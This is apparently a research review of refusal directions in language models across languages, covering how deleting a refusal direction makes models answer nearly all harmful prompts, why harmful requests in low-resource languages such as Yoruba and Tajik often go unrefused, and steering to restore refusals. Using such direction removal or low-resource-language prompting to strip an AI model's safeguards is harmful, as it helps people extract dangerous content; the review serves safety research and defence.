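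*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a model pretrained mainly on English, Chinese and code. Masked diffusion models start from an answer made of blanks and fill them in over several rounds, whereas ordinary chat models write from left to right. Removing the English refusal direction cut refusals of Chinese prompts from 97% to 1%, and removing the Chinese direction cut refusals of English prompts from 86% to 3%. The best directions in the two languages also came from nearby layers and tokens.

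The exact figures are doubtful for two reasons. Elsewhere in the paper, the same model refuses 97% of the English test prompts, so the two starting rates look swapped. The refusal count also relies on English phrases such as "I cannot", so it would miss a refusal written in Chinese. After the removal, a separate judge model, Llama Guard 2, still rated 31% of the answers to Chinese prompts as safe, compared with 9% for English prompts. Transfer was strong by either measure, but English and Chinese are this model's strongest languages.

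Shnaidman and colleagues also applied LLaDA's refusal direction to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which generates text from left to right, and found no measurable effect. They attribute this to the difference in architecture, but separate training would be enough to explain it, since two independently trained networks would not be expected to use the same coordinates. Transfer between languages can work because it happens inside one network.

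### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse, so its weak transfer might not be typical. Ivanova therefore repeated the procedure with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on one model, Qwen2.5-14B. She machine-translated the prompts and checked them using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, which are related to the three languages to different degrees. She was least confident about the Bashkir translations.

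The table shows the model's compliance rates on harmful prompts, first without intervention and then after removing a direction computed from each of the four languages. The figure in brackets is the normalised effect, which Ivanova uses to compare languages with different starting rates.

| Direction from | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
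| (nothing removed) | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% (1.0) | 99.8% (1.0) | 97.7% (0.8) | 99.1% (0.9) |
| Belarusian | 93.2% (0.9) | 95.5% (0.9) | 89.5% (0.1) | 96.5% (0.6) |
| Bashkir | 5.9% (0.0) | 43.9% (0.3) | 72.2% (−1.3) | 84.6% (−0.9) |
| Tajik | 33.2% (0.3) | 71.9% (0.6) | 88.6% (0.1) | 92.0% (0.0) |

Raw compliance figures are misleading when compliance is already near 100%. Compliance with Tajik prompts is 92.0% both before and after the Tajik direction is removed, so the high rate afterward does not show that removal reduced refusal. Removing the English direction raises compliance by only 7 points in Tajik, compared with 75 in Belarusian, but Tajik compliance could rise by at most 8 points.

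The normalised effect divides the change by the largest increase that was possible:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{after} - c_{before}}{1 - c_{before}}$$

where $c$ is the compliance rate as a fraction. For the Bashkir direction on Bashkir prompts, compliance went from 0.879 to 0.722, so

$$\Delta = \frac{0.722 - 0.879}{1 - 0.879} = \frac{-0.157}{0.121} \approx -1.3$$

A value of 1 means that the model stopped refusing altogether, and 0 means that nothing changed. Negative values need more care, because they can go far below −1 when the starting rate is high. Rearranging the formula makes them easier to interpret:

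$$1 - \Delta = \frac{1 - c_{after}}{1 - c_{before}}$$

The right-hand side is the refusal rate after the removal divided by the rate before it. In the Bashkir example, the model refused 12.1% of the Bashkir prompts before and 27.8% after, a ratio of 2.3, so removing the supposed refusal direction more than doubled refusals.

Removing the English refusal direction makes the model comply with nearly every Belarusian prompt, and removing the Belarusian direction has nearly the same effect on English prompts. Removing the English direction also raised the share of Belarusian answers that the judge rated harmful from 16% to 91%, so the extra compliance did not consist of harmless or garbled replies.

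Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions "fail to reliably modulate refusal behavior on any target". The Bashkir direction has almost no effect on English and the wrong effect on Bashkir and Tajik. But the conclusion is too strong for the Tajik direction, which raised compliance with Belarusian prompts from 24.7% to 71.9% and with English prompts from 4.9% to 33.2% (95% confidence interval 29.6% to 37.2%). The Bashkir direction also raised compliance with Belarusian prompts by 19 percentage points. Both directions are much weaker than the English one, but they evidently contain part of what the model uses to refuse.

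The normalised effect is imprecise when the model refuses few prompts to begin with. At a compliance rate of 92%, the model refuses only about 46 of 572 Tajik prompts, so each prompt that changes moves the effect by about two hundredths. The Belarusian direction's effect of 0.13 on Bashkir comes from a net change of about nine prompts, and the confidence interval for the resulting rate includes the starting rate. Ivanova obtained the intervals by resampling the judge's labels for the test prompts. They therefore reflect chance variation in which prompts were in the test, but not how much a direction would change if she had computed it from a different 128 harmful prompts.

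She also found less parallelism than the earlier study. Only the Belarusian direction lay close to the English one, while those for Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba diverged substantially. At layer 30, where she had extracted the English direction, its cosine with the Bashkir direction was about −0.01. Across all layers, however, the Bashkir signal aligned best with English at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal at about layers 20 to 25. Similarity at a single layer therefore predicts behaviour poorly. Deleting the Tajik direction still weakened refusal in English, although the two directions are nearly at right angles at layer 30.

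### Why some languages give weak directions

The English row of the table suggests that all four languages share a refusal mechanism. Deleting the English direction prevents 81% of the model's refusals in Bashkir and 89% in Tajik. If those refusals came from a separate mechanism, the deletion should have had less effect. The row gives no evidence about the many prompts that the model never refused, since there was no refusal to remove.

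Another interpretation is that languages share the mechanism only to the extent that the model has learned to refuse in them. Ivanova describes a gradient and sorts languages into safety-aligned, partially aligned and strongly misaligned ones. Together, the two studies fit this description. The Thai direction transferred well in Qwen2.5-7B, which complied with 21% of Thai prompts, and so did the Belarusian direction in Qwen2.5-14B, which complied with 25% of Belarusian prompts. The Yoruba direction worked somewhat better in gemma, which complied with 57% of Yoruba prompts, than in the two models that complied with 74% and 83%. The Bashkir and Tajik directions worked poorly, and compliance in those languages was about 90%. However, the comparison mixes models and languages, and it has very few data points between 25% and 57% compliance.

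The same gradient would appear if all the languages shared one direction but researchers had too little data to estimate it well. The harmful average is supposed to come from 128 prompts that the model tends to refuse. At a refusal rate of 8%, finding 128 such prompts in Tajik would take about 1,600 harmful prompts, though this estimate is rough because the filter uses the refusal score and not the judge's label. With too few refused prompts, the average is noisy. If the sample includes prompts that the model would have answered, the difference between the harmful and harmless averages reflects topic more and refusal less. Having few refusals also makes it harder to identify the refusal tokens, and a bad token list leads to a bad choice among the candidate vectors. Errors in the Bashkir translations would also make both averages less accurate.

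Some of the evidence counts against a simple shortage of examples. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) obtained a useful direction in English from 32 harmful prompts, far fewer than 128. At Tajik's refusal rate, getting 32 refused prompts would take about 400 harmful ones. A shortage also does not easily explain why deleting the Bashkir direction caused a net increase of about 90 refusals, since deleting a noisy vector should have little effect. The direction may have contained something the model needs to handle Bashkir at all, so that deleting it produced confused replies that the judge counted as refusals.

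To test whether the Tajik direction is weak because too few of the prompts behind it were refused, researchers could compute an English direction from only ten or twenty refused prompts, or from a mixture of mostly answered ones, and see whether it becomes as weak. If it did, the Tajik result would not require a different mechanism. They could also try more Tajik prompts until the model refused 128 of them, and see whether the direction computed from those is stronger.

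For now, the simplest explanation of the Tajik results seems to be a shared mechanism with poorly estimated directions, because the Tajik direction works partly and the English one works almost fully. The Bashkir results fit this explanation less well. Deleting the English direction prevented 81% of the Bashkir refusals, but deleting the nearly parallel Belarusian direction prevented only 13%. Something in the English vector that the Belarusian one lacks apparently matters for Bashkir. All of these results come from a single model, and Ivanova notes that the shift between layers may be specific to that model.

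### More than one direction within a language

Researchers comparing refusal across languages have assumed that each language has a single refusal direction. Joad and colleagues tested that assumption in English by computing separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Some kinds concerned safety, such as refusals of requests for hate speech or help with a crime. Others were refusals of harmless requests that were too vague to answer, exceeded the model's abilities, or treated it as a person with a body.

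In Gemma, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. The safety directions were more similar to one another than to the rest. But adding any of the 11 directions to the activations had almost the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together, and the directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. The direction from vague requests, for example, produced short expressions of confusion. At the strengths used for the main results, Gemma refused over 90% of both kinds of prompt with every direction, so any differences between directions would have been hard to see. The researchers report the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones at lower strengths.

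The directions differed more clearly when they were deleted. On a pool of harmful prompts that the models normally refused, deleting a direction computed from one kind of refusal reversed 0% to 14% of Gemma's refusals. Deleting a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds reversed 81% in Gemma, 87% in Qwen and 70% in Llama. The researchers explain this with an analysis of the features that make up the activations. A small core of features was active in every kind of refusal, and many others were active in only one or a few.

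These experiments did not compare languages, but they affect how to interpret comparisons between languages. Two directions can both control refusal even if the cosine between them is only 0.5. A direction also depends on which refusals are averaged to compute it. The few refusals that a model gives in Tajik might mostly be replies saying that it does not understand the request, in which case the Tajik direction would resemble the one for vague requests instead of the one for harm. The English row of Ivanova's table is evidence against this, because removing the English direction left only 11% of the refusals in Tajik. In the English experiments, removing a safety direction left about 30% to 50% of the refusals that had nothing to do with safety.

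*Minionese* (2026) reviews two further challenges to the idea of a single refusal direction. One is the finding by Wollschläger and colleagues that there are families of directions, called concept cones, in which every member can control refusal. If a model has many such directions, a German direction and a Thai direction could differ and still each work in every language. Success in the removal test would therefore not by itself establish that the languages share exactly one direction.

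According to the same review, Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, the first at the instruction and the second at the tokens after it. Models could still represent a request as harmful when they failed to refuse it. The directions that transfer between languages all come from the tokens after the instruction. Wang and colleagues therefore describe their analysis as downstream of the step that identifies harm. They also report that harmful and harmless prompts are less clearly separated in most other languages than in English, even where the directions agree.

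## Why a harmful request in another language fails to trigger refusal

Deleting the English refusal direction weakens refusal in every language researchers have tested, so when a model answers a harmful request in Yoruba, it has a refusal mechanism that the request did not trigger. The model may not have understood the request, may have understood the words without registering the harm, or may have registered the harm and answered anyway. These failures need different fixes. For example, strengthening the refusal direction does little for a model that cannot read the language.

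In the small open models studied so far, the most common failure seems to be that harmful requests in low-resource languages move the activations towards refusal, but not far enough to trigger it. For the languages with the least data, studies disagree about whether the models detect harm at all.

### Harm and refusal as separate signals

A model can recognize a request as harmful without refusing it only if it represents harmfulness and refusal separately. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, using the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the chat format that follows it. Earlier studies computed the refusal direction at the second of these tokens. The model has processed the whole request by either token, so both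 activations can carry information about all of it.

Leaving out the chat-format tokens after the instruction lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 100% to 85% in Llama-2, from 96% to 59% in Llama-3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2. Part of the decision to refuse therefore forms only after the request ends.

The researchers then examined harmful requests that the models had answered and harmless ones that they had refused. At each layer, they checked whether a prompt's activation lay closer to the average for refused harmful requests or to the average for answered harmless ones. At the last instruction token, the harmful requests still lay closer to the harmful average, and the harmless requests lay closer to the harmless one. At the last token of the chat format, this pattern reversed. Activations at the end of the instruction therefore mainly reflect whether the request is harmful,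 while those at the end of the chat format mainly reflect whether the model will refuse.

To test this causally, Zhao and colleagues set a task in which harm and refusal lead to opposite answers. They asked the models to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a request could cause harm. For a harmless request, the correct answer is "No", which is also a typical refusal word. Adding the harmfulness direction, computed at the last instruction token, changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The cosine similarity between the two directions averaged only about 0.1 in Llama-2.

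The harm signal often remains when a model fails to refuse. A simple detector based on this signal flagged 94% of the harmful requests that Llama-2 had answered, 59% for Llama-3 and 55% for Qwen2. Fine-tuning the models on examples of compliance made them answer harmful requests but hardly changed the signal. These results show that a model can register harm without refusing, but Zhao and colleagues did not compare languages, so the results don't show whether this happens in Yoruba.

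### Understanding the request

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) extends Wang and colleagues' PolyRefuse prompts to 23 languages and measures refusals of harmful and harmless prompts separately. It also tests the models on Global-MMLU, a translated multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. The table shows the four languages for which the paper reports both refusals and exam scores.

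| Model | Language | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Swahili | 86.2% | 1.0% | 28.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Amharic | 72.7% | 14.4% | 23.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Sinhala | 67.0% | 5.8% | 27.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Yoruba | 66.6% | 30.4% | 23.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Swahili | 38.6% | 0.8% | 34.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Amharic | 9.8% | 7.0% | 30.3% |
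| Llama-3.1-8B | Sinhala | 40.9% | 4.8% | 33.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yoruba | 20.8% | 9.8% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Swahili | 22.9% | 9.0% | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Amharic | 4.4% | 5.4% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sinhala | 41.4% | 11.6% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yoruba | 43.5% | 39.8% | 27.9% |

Most exam scores are close to chance, so the models understand these languages poorly or at least cannot answer academic questions in them. Gemma scores no better than chance on the Amharic exam, yet it refuses 73% of harmful prompts in Amharic and only 14% of harmless ones. Recognising a harmful request evidently takes much less understanding than passing an exam. Llama does better than Gemma on the exam in all four languages but refuses far fewer harmful prompts, so poor understanding alone cannot explain why Llama refuses less.

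Qwen is the model most likely to be failing because it does not understand the prompts. It refuses about two in five Yoruba prompts whether they are harmful or not, perhaps because many of its "refusals" are replies that it does not understand the question. In Amharic, it refuses almost no prompts, harmful or harmless.

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026), native speakers found more direct signs of misunderstanding. Qwen2.5 answered a Twi question in French and mistook it for Wolof, and Mistral answered Amharic prompts with strings that are not Amharic words. Oppong and colleagues nevertheless argue that the models often understand requests but fail to refuse them. Their main example is a Swahili answer in which Mistral went along with a request for help selling stolen goods. But according to the note on that example, Mistral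 did not understand the literal version of the prompt and had only a limited understanding of the localised one, so the example is poor evidence for their argument.

Misunderstanding matters less in languages with plenty of data. The differences that Zhou and colleagues found in Spanish and Chinese hardly changed when they counted only requests the model could restate correctly.

### English as an internal pivot

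Wang and colleagues cite several studies finding that models trained mostly on English text often use English as an implicit pivot when processing other languages. On this account, the middle layers represent a Thai request in a form close to its English equivalent, and the last layers turn the result back into Thai. A refusal mechanism learned in English would then work on any request the model converts successfully, and would fail if the harmful part got lost in the conversion.

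Refusal directions transfer between languages, which fits this account, but they would also transfer if all languages shared a representation no closer to English than to German. One result from Aziz and colleagues favours a shared representation that is not purely English. They computed a single direction from ten high-resource languages. In Qwen and Gemma, removing it reduced refusals more than removing the English direction did, and in Llama the two had about the same effect. However, the pooled direction also came from more data, which may have made it more accurate.

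If the models convert requests into an English form, the conversion is incomplete for the African languages that Oppong and colleagues studied. They plotted activations from a middle layer on a plane fitted to English prompts. Hausa, Twi and Amharic prompts generally formed their own clusters, separate from the harmful English prompts.

### Separation between harmful and harmless prompts

Wang and colleagues explain the failures by what happens after the model has processed the words, namely that it separates harmful from harmless prompts less clearly in other languages than in English. They measured the separation with the silhouette score. For one prompt, let $a$ be its average distance to the other prompts in its own group and $b$ its average distance to the prompts in the other group. The score is

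$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

and the score for a language is the average over all prompts. It is close to 1 if the groups are compact and far apart, about 0 if they overlap, and negative if prompts tend to lie nearer to the wrong group. A prompt at an average distance of 3 from its own group and 4 from the other scores 0.25.

The table shows the silhouette scores for five languages, with the compliance rates on harmful prompts in brackets.

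| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 (1.9%) | 0.39 (9.6%) | 0.31 (0.4%) |
| German | 0.22 (3.5%) | 0.24 (13.5%) | 0.29 (1.4%) |
| Chinese | 0.23 (11.9%) | 0.20 (14.9%) | 0.28 (3.1%) |
| Thai | 0.24 (10.0%) | 0.21 (21.0%) | 0.28 (4.5%) |
| Yoruba | 0.32 (82.9%) | 0.29 (74.0%) | 0.23 (56.6%) |

English has the highest score in every model, as the explanation predicts, but the Yoruba scores contradict the explanation in two of the three models. Llama's score is higher in Yoruba than in German, yet it complies with 83% of the harmful Yoruba prompts, compared with 3.5% of the German ones. Only gemma has its lowest score in Yoruba.

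Wang and colleagues say that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones. The formula allows this because it measures the gap relative to the spread. With $a = 1$ and $b = 1.5$, the score is 0.33, higher than in the example above, although the gap between the two distances is half as large. The score is therefore an unreliable measure of what they want to explain, and it doesn't measure where the groups lie relative to the point at which the model refuses.

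In Ivanova's experiments on Qwen2.5-14B, the scores do broadly follow refusal.

| Language | Silhouette score | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 0.085 | 61.5% |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92.0% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 87.9% |

Ivanova followed the same procedure as Wang and colleagues, so the difference between their results probably comes from the model. But the two studies do not support using the silhouette score to predict compliance with harmful prompts across models. Qwen2.5-14B separates harmful from harmless Yoruba prompts much less clearly than Qwen2.5-7B does (a silhouette score of 0.085 against 0.29), yet it complies with fewer of the harmful ones. The low Bashkir score may also partly reflect the choice of layer, because Ivanova measured every language at layer 30, and the Bashkir signal aligned best with English in a later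 layer.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that the position of a prompt matters more than the quality of the clusters. Harmful prompts that the models had answered lay between the refused harmful prompts and the harmless ones. The researchers computed the vector from the refused harmful prompts to the answered ones and subtracted it from the activations on the answered prompts. Compliance fell from 100% to 25% or less in all three models and all six languages tested, which did not include Yoruba. Some of these figures rest on few prompts. For example, gemma had answered only about eight harmful prompts in German.

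### Harm registered but too weakly

A model can separate harmful from harmless prompts and still refuse neither. Suppose it refuses whenever the activations reach 6 on some scale along the refusal direction. If harmful English prompts score about 9 and harmless ones about 1, it refuses only the harmful ones. If the same prompts in Yoruba score 5 and −3, respectively, the two groups are just as far apart, but the model answers both.

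Aziz and colleagues found such a shift in Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over the three models, refusals of harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in ten high-resource languages to 43.9% in six low-resource ones. They scored each prompt by how far its activations extended along the direction computed from the high-resource languages. They then measured how well the scores separated harmful from harmless prompts using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation). Most languages had an AUC above 0.85, and even the lowest were far above chance, but harmful prompts scored lower on average in the low-resource languages. Adding the direction restored many refusals, and it had to be added more strongly in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones to reach their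 highest refusal rate.

The high AUC supports the idea that the models detect harmful requests but do not refuse them. But PolyRefuse's harmful and harmless prompts differ in topic too, so a direction that detected only the topic would also give a high AUC.

*Minionese* avoids much of this problem. It pairs 385 harmful English prompts with harmless counterparts, which GPT-5.4 wrote by replacing only the harmful phrase, so that a letter inciting violence became one encouraging peace. The paper translates all the prompts into 17 other languages, sorts the 18 languages into four tiers by amount of training data, and tests Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. The benchmark also contains reworded and partly translated prompts, but the results here are for plain translation. Its "attack success rate" is a compliance rate that counts every answer other than a refusal. For Llama, this rate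 rose from about 8% in the highest tier, which includes German and Chinese, to over 70% in the two lowest, and reached 100% in Yoruba.

The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations in each language and layer to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. In the three upper language tiers, the probes had an AUC of at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards. These tiers include Swahili, in which Qwen complied with 96% of the harmful prompts and Aya with 95%. In Yoruba and Zulu, which are in the lowest tier, the probes performed close to chance in the late layers.

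*Minionese* calls the Swahili pattern "subthreshold activation", meaning that the activations contain information about harm but do not extend far enough along the refusal direction to cause a refusal. When the researchers classified the failure in each language and layer, most cases were mixed, with both the harm signal and the refusal signal weak. In a few cases in the lowest tier, the harm signal was too weak to lead to refusal. They found no case where the harm signal was strong but the refusal signal was suppressed. The model therefore seems to fail to refuse because a weakened harm signal produces too little refusal.

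The gap between harmful and harmless prompts along the main refusal direction also shrank outside English. For Qwen, it fell from 9.7 in English to an average of 5.3 in the other languages (about 55% of the English gap). For Aya, it fell from 6.1 to 3.8 (62%), and for Llama, from 2.8 to 0.75 (27%). In the lowest tier, the gap was close to zero. These averages may be somewhat too high, because the researchers adjusted the direction to keep the gap large both in English and in other languages.

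*Minionese* also compared the probes of different languages by the angle between them, where 0° means that they rely on the same information and 90° that they have nothing in common. The angles to the English probe were 40° to 65° for languages in the highest tier and about 85° to 90° for those in the lowest. These angles don't necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues' finding of parallel directions. Each probe had thousands of parameters fitted to only 770 prompts, so many different probes would have classified the prompts equally well. Two probes can therefore be far apart even if the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts is the same in both languages.

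The researchers also compared the strength of the harm signal at the end of the instruction with that of the refusal signal at the end of the chat format. If a stronger harm signal simply produced a stronger refusal signal, the two should correlate positively across languages. They did in Qwen (0.53), but the correlation was negative in Llama (−0.68) and Aya (−0.79). The paper does not explain this result, and it describes its account of the causes as correlational.

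### The disagreement about Yoruba

Aziz and colleagues found an AUC far above chance in every low-resource language, including Yoruba, whereas *Minionese* found no usable harm signal in Yoruba in the late layers. One likely reason is the choice of layers, since Aziz and colleagues measured at layers 10 to 20. Another is the choice of prompts. A bomb recipe is easier to distinguish from a tiramisu recipe than two letters that differ in one phrase are from each other, and machine translation into Yoruba may blur that phrase.

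Each probe in *Minionese*, though, was trained on the language it was tested in, so it could learn which Swahili or Yoruba words tend to appear in harmful prompts. Aziz and colleagues' direction came only from high-resource languages, so it could not rely on such words. Its success in low-resource languages is therefore better evidence than the probes' results that the model represents harm in a common form. Applying their direction to the prompt pairs from *Minionese* would show how much of that success is due to topic.

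Both studies also measured harm mainly at the last token of the input, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations mostly encode refusal. A prompt that the model is about to answer should look more harmless there than at the end of the instruction. The late-layer result for Yoruba may therefore understate how strongly the models had encoded harm earlier.

Aziz and colleagues built a classifier from the models' activations, added the direction whenever it labelled a prompt harmful, and examined the harmful prompts that the models still did not refuse. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of these prompts. In Qwen, it had labelled 68% of them harmful, but adding the direction had not produced a refusal. In Llama, the two kinds of failure were about equally common. The classifier is not part of the model, so its misses don't prove that the model failed to detect harm. But the difference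 between Gemma and Qwen suggests that models can fail in the same languages for different reasons.

### How much of the English signal four African languages keep

Oppong and colleagues measured the refusal signal in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They built a dataset, LoDNA, from Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that a model should not answer. For each question, native speakers corrected a machine translation to produce a literal version, then wrote a localised version with the phrasing and references their community would use.

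For each language, the researchers computed a refusal direction at layer 16 and the last input token. They compared the resulting vector $r_\ell$ with the English one, $r_{en}$, by what they call the retained component:

$$\text{retained component} = \frac{r_{en} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{en} \cdot r_{en}} \times 100\%$$

The retained component is the share of the English vector that the other language reproduces in the same direction. It equals the cosine similarity of the two vectors multiplied by the ratio of the other vector's length to the English one's. For literal Swahili prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, the dot product of the two vectors is 4.73 and that of the English vector with itself is 17.32, so the retained component is 4.73 / 17.32 = 27.3%. The cosine is 0.46, so the Swahili vector must be about 59% as long as the English one. The signal is weaker both because the Swahili vector points in a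 somewhat different direction and because it is shorter.

The table shows the retained component for literal prompts, followed by the figure for localised ones.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 27.3% / 27.7% | −7.4% / −7.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |
| Twi | 5.8% / 4.9% | 3.7% / 2.4% | 8.6% / 6.6% |
| Hausa | −1.6% / −3.7% | −0.6% / −2.9% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
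| Amharic | −7.4% / −7.6% | 2.1% / 1.9% | −1.2% / 0.5% |

Every figure is below 10% except the one for Swahili in Llama, and about half are negative, meaning that harmful prompts lay slightly further from refusal than safe ones did. Llama's behaviour fits these measurements, since in Aziz and colleagues' tests it refused 38.6% of harmful prompts in Swahili and 9.8% in Amharic. Qwen's fits less well, since its retained component is about −1% in both languages but it refused 22.9% of the Swahili prompts and 4.4% of the Amharic ones.

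Comparing literal and localised translations tests whether local phrasing causes the failure. If it did, literal translations should keep much more of the English signal. They kept more in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and language, but never by more than about three percentage points. The signal had already almost disappeared in the literal translations, so local idiom explains little of the loss. The vectors for the two versions were also nearly identical, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996, but this is less informative than it looks because both had the same average over safe prompts subtracted from them.

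Oppong and colleagues also estimated how likely the models were to produce one of a list of standard refusal phrases. The probability averaged 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localised ones, so localisation again had almost no effect. These figures probably far understate how often the models refuse, because the measure misses refusals worded in other ways. In Swahili the probability averaged about 0.2%, yet Llama and Qwen refused 39% and 23% of Aziz and colleagues' Swahili prompts, although those prompts were different.

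### Why the geometry conflicts with the parallel directions

Wang and colleagues found roughly parallel refusal directions across languages, while Oppong and colleagues found that the directions for four African languages had almost no alignment with the English one. The choice of languages explains part of the difference. Wang and colleagues' study included none of those four, and Ivanova also found that the Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir directions diverged from the English one.

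The layer may matter too. Oppong and colleagues took their main measurements at layer 16 in every model. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the similarity between languages peaked around layer 12 in Llama and layers 15 to 19 in Qwen2.5-7B. Layer 16 is therefore past the peak in Llama but within the peak range in Qwen, even though the retained component there was still below 9%. The studies also differed in their choice of token, as Wang and colleagues chose the most effective of all the tokens after the instruction, whereas Oppong and colleagues used only the last.

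A more serious problem is the choice of safe prompts. PolyRefuse uses the same safe prompts in every language, so differences in topic and style largely cancel out between languages. Oppong and colleagues took their safe prompts from a different source for English than for the African languages. The Twi prompts came from a collection of sentences paired with English translations, and the Swahili and Hausa prompts came from a set of instructions. Each vector therefore contains the difference between two datasets as well as the difference between harmful and safe prompts. This can lower the retained component, or make it negative, even if the harm signal is the same in both languages.

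The two studies also selected harmful prompts differently. Wang and colleagues kept only those that the model leaned towards refusing in the language concerned, while Oppong and colleagues used all of them. Their findings are therefore partly compatible, because the refusals a model does give in a language may use the same direction as in English even if the average harmful prompt in that language barely moves the model's activations along it.

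Oppong and colleagues did not test whether removing or adding a direction changed refusals. Ivanova's Tajik direction affected refusal in English despite a cosine near zero, so a low cosine does not prove that a model refuses in two languages by separate mechanisms. Oppong and colleagues used the English direction as their control, arguing that models of this size have no suitable African language. But Llama-3.1-8B refuses harmful prompts reliably in German and French. Measuring the retained component in those languages, again with safe prompts from different sources, would show how much of the loss comes from the method. If German also kept less than 10%, the low figures for Twi and Hausa would be weak evidence about why models fail to refuse in them.

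## Adding the English refusal direction at run time

Harmful prompts in low-resource languages often move a model's activations towards refusal, but not far enough for the model to refuse. Steering addresses this by pushing the activations further along the refusal direction.

Adding the English refusal direction at run time restores almost all the missing refusals in languages where the model already refuses most harmful prompts, and about half in languages where it refuses few. It can also make the model refuse harmless requests, and several of the multilingual experiments did not check for that.

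### Addition and clamping

Wang and colleagues add the direction at a single layer ($x' = x + \alpha r$). This is enough, probably because the vector stays in the residual stream, where all later layers can read it. To remove refusal, they have to delete the direction at every layer, because a later layer could otherwise write it back.

If $r$ keeps its original length and $\alpha$ is 1, adding $r$ moves the average activation for harmless English prompts to the average for harmful ones. A smaller $\alpha$ moves it part of the way.

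Clamping sets a minimum instead of adding a fixed amount:

$$h' = h + \max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot v)\, v$$

Here $v$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and the projection $h \cdot v$ measures how far the activation $h$ extends along it. $\alpha$ is now the minimum projection. With $\alpha = 6$, an activation with a projection of 1.5 gains 4.5 to reach 6, while one with a projection of 7 stays the same. The rest of the activation doesn't change, so if $v$ is $(1, 0)$, the activation $(1.5, 2)$ becomes $(6, 2)$.

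A third operation amplifies individual neurons. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) identifies a set of neurons that matter for safety in English and multiplies their outputs by a factor greater than 1 at run time. Harmful answers became less common in several languages, which suggests that those languages use some of the same neurons.

### How much compliance addition removes

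Wang and colleagues added refusal directions from English, German and Thai prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Compliance with harmful prompts fell to near zero in most languages, whichever source language they used. With the English direction, Gemma's compliance fell to 0% in most languages. The exception was Yoruba, where compliance remained higher with all three directions. In Gemma, the English direction reduced Yoruba compliance only from 58% to 28%.

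Ivanova added the English direction to Qwen2.5-14B and found a similar split. The table combines her results with the Yoruba result. The last column shows how much of the original compliance disappeared.

| Language | Model | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | Qwen2.5-14B | 24% | 1% | 96% |
| Bashkir | Qwen2.5-14B | 88% | 41% | 53% |
| Tajik | Qwen2.5-14B | 92% | 43% | 53% |
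| Yoruba | Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 28% | 52% |

Ivanova describes the effect as weakest in Tajik, but compliance there started higher than in Bashkir and fell by the same proportion. Compliance fell by about half in three languages across two models, but this may be a coincidence, since the models and doses differ.

She attributes the partial effect to the model's weak representation of these languages, which leaves the English direction little to act on. Too low a steering strength would also produce a partial effect, since low-resource languages needed a higher strength in tests by Aziz and colleagues. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Ivanova reports raising the strength for the languages that responded least.

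Neither study tested harmless prompts after adding the direction. A model that refused every request would also comply with 0% of harmful ones, so the near-zero compliance rates show that the direction controls refusal in these languages but not that it makes the models safer to deploy. Wang and colleagues present the experiment as a test of control and say they do not evaluate defences.

### Why steering also blocks harmless requests

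Addition and clamping affect every prompt, harmful or not. The invented model from earlier refuses whenever the projection reaches 6, and its Yoruba prompts have lower projections than its English ones.

| Prompt | Start | Add 2 | Add 6 | Clamp at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, English | 9 | 11 | 15 | 9 |
| Harmless, English | 1 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Harmful, Yoruba | 5 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| Harmless, Yoruba | −3 | −1 | 3 | 6 |

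Adding the English refusal direction at strength 2 corrects the Yoruba failure without making the model refuse harmless prompts. Strength 6 also corrects it, but makes the model refuse harmless English prompts. If a third language needed strength 6, no single strength would suit all three languages, and the operator would have to detect the language and adjust the strength.

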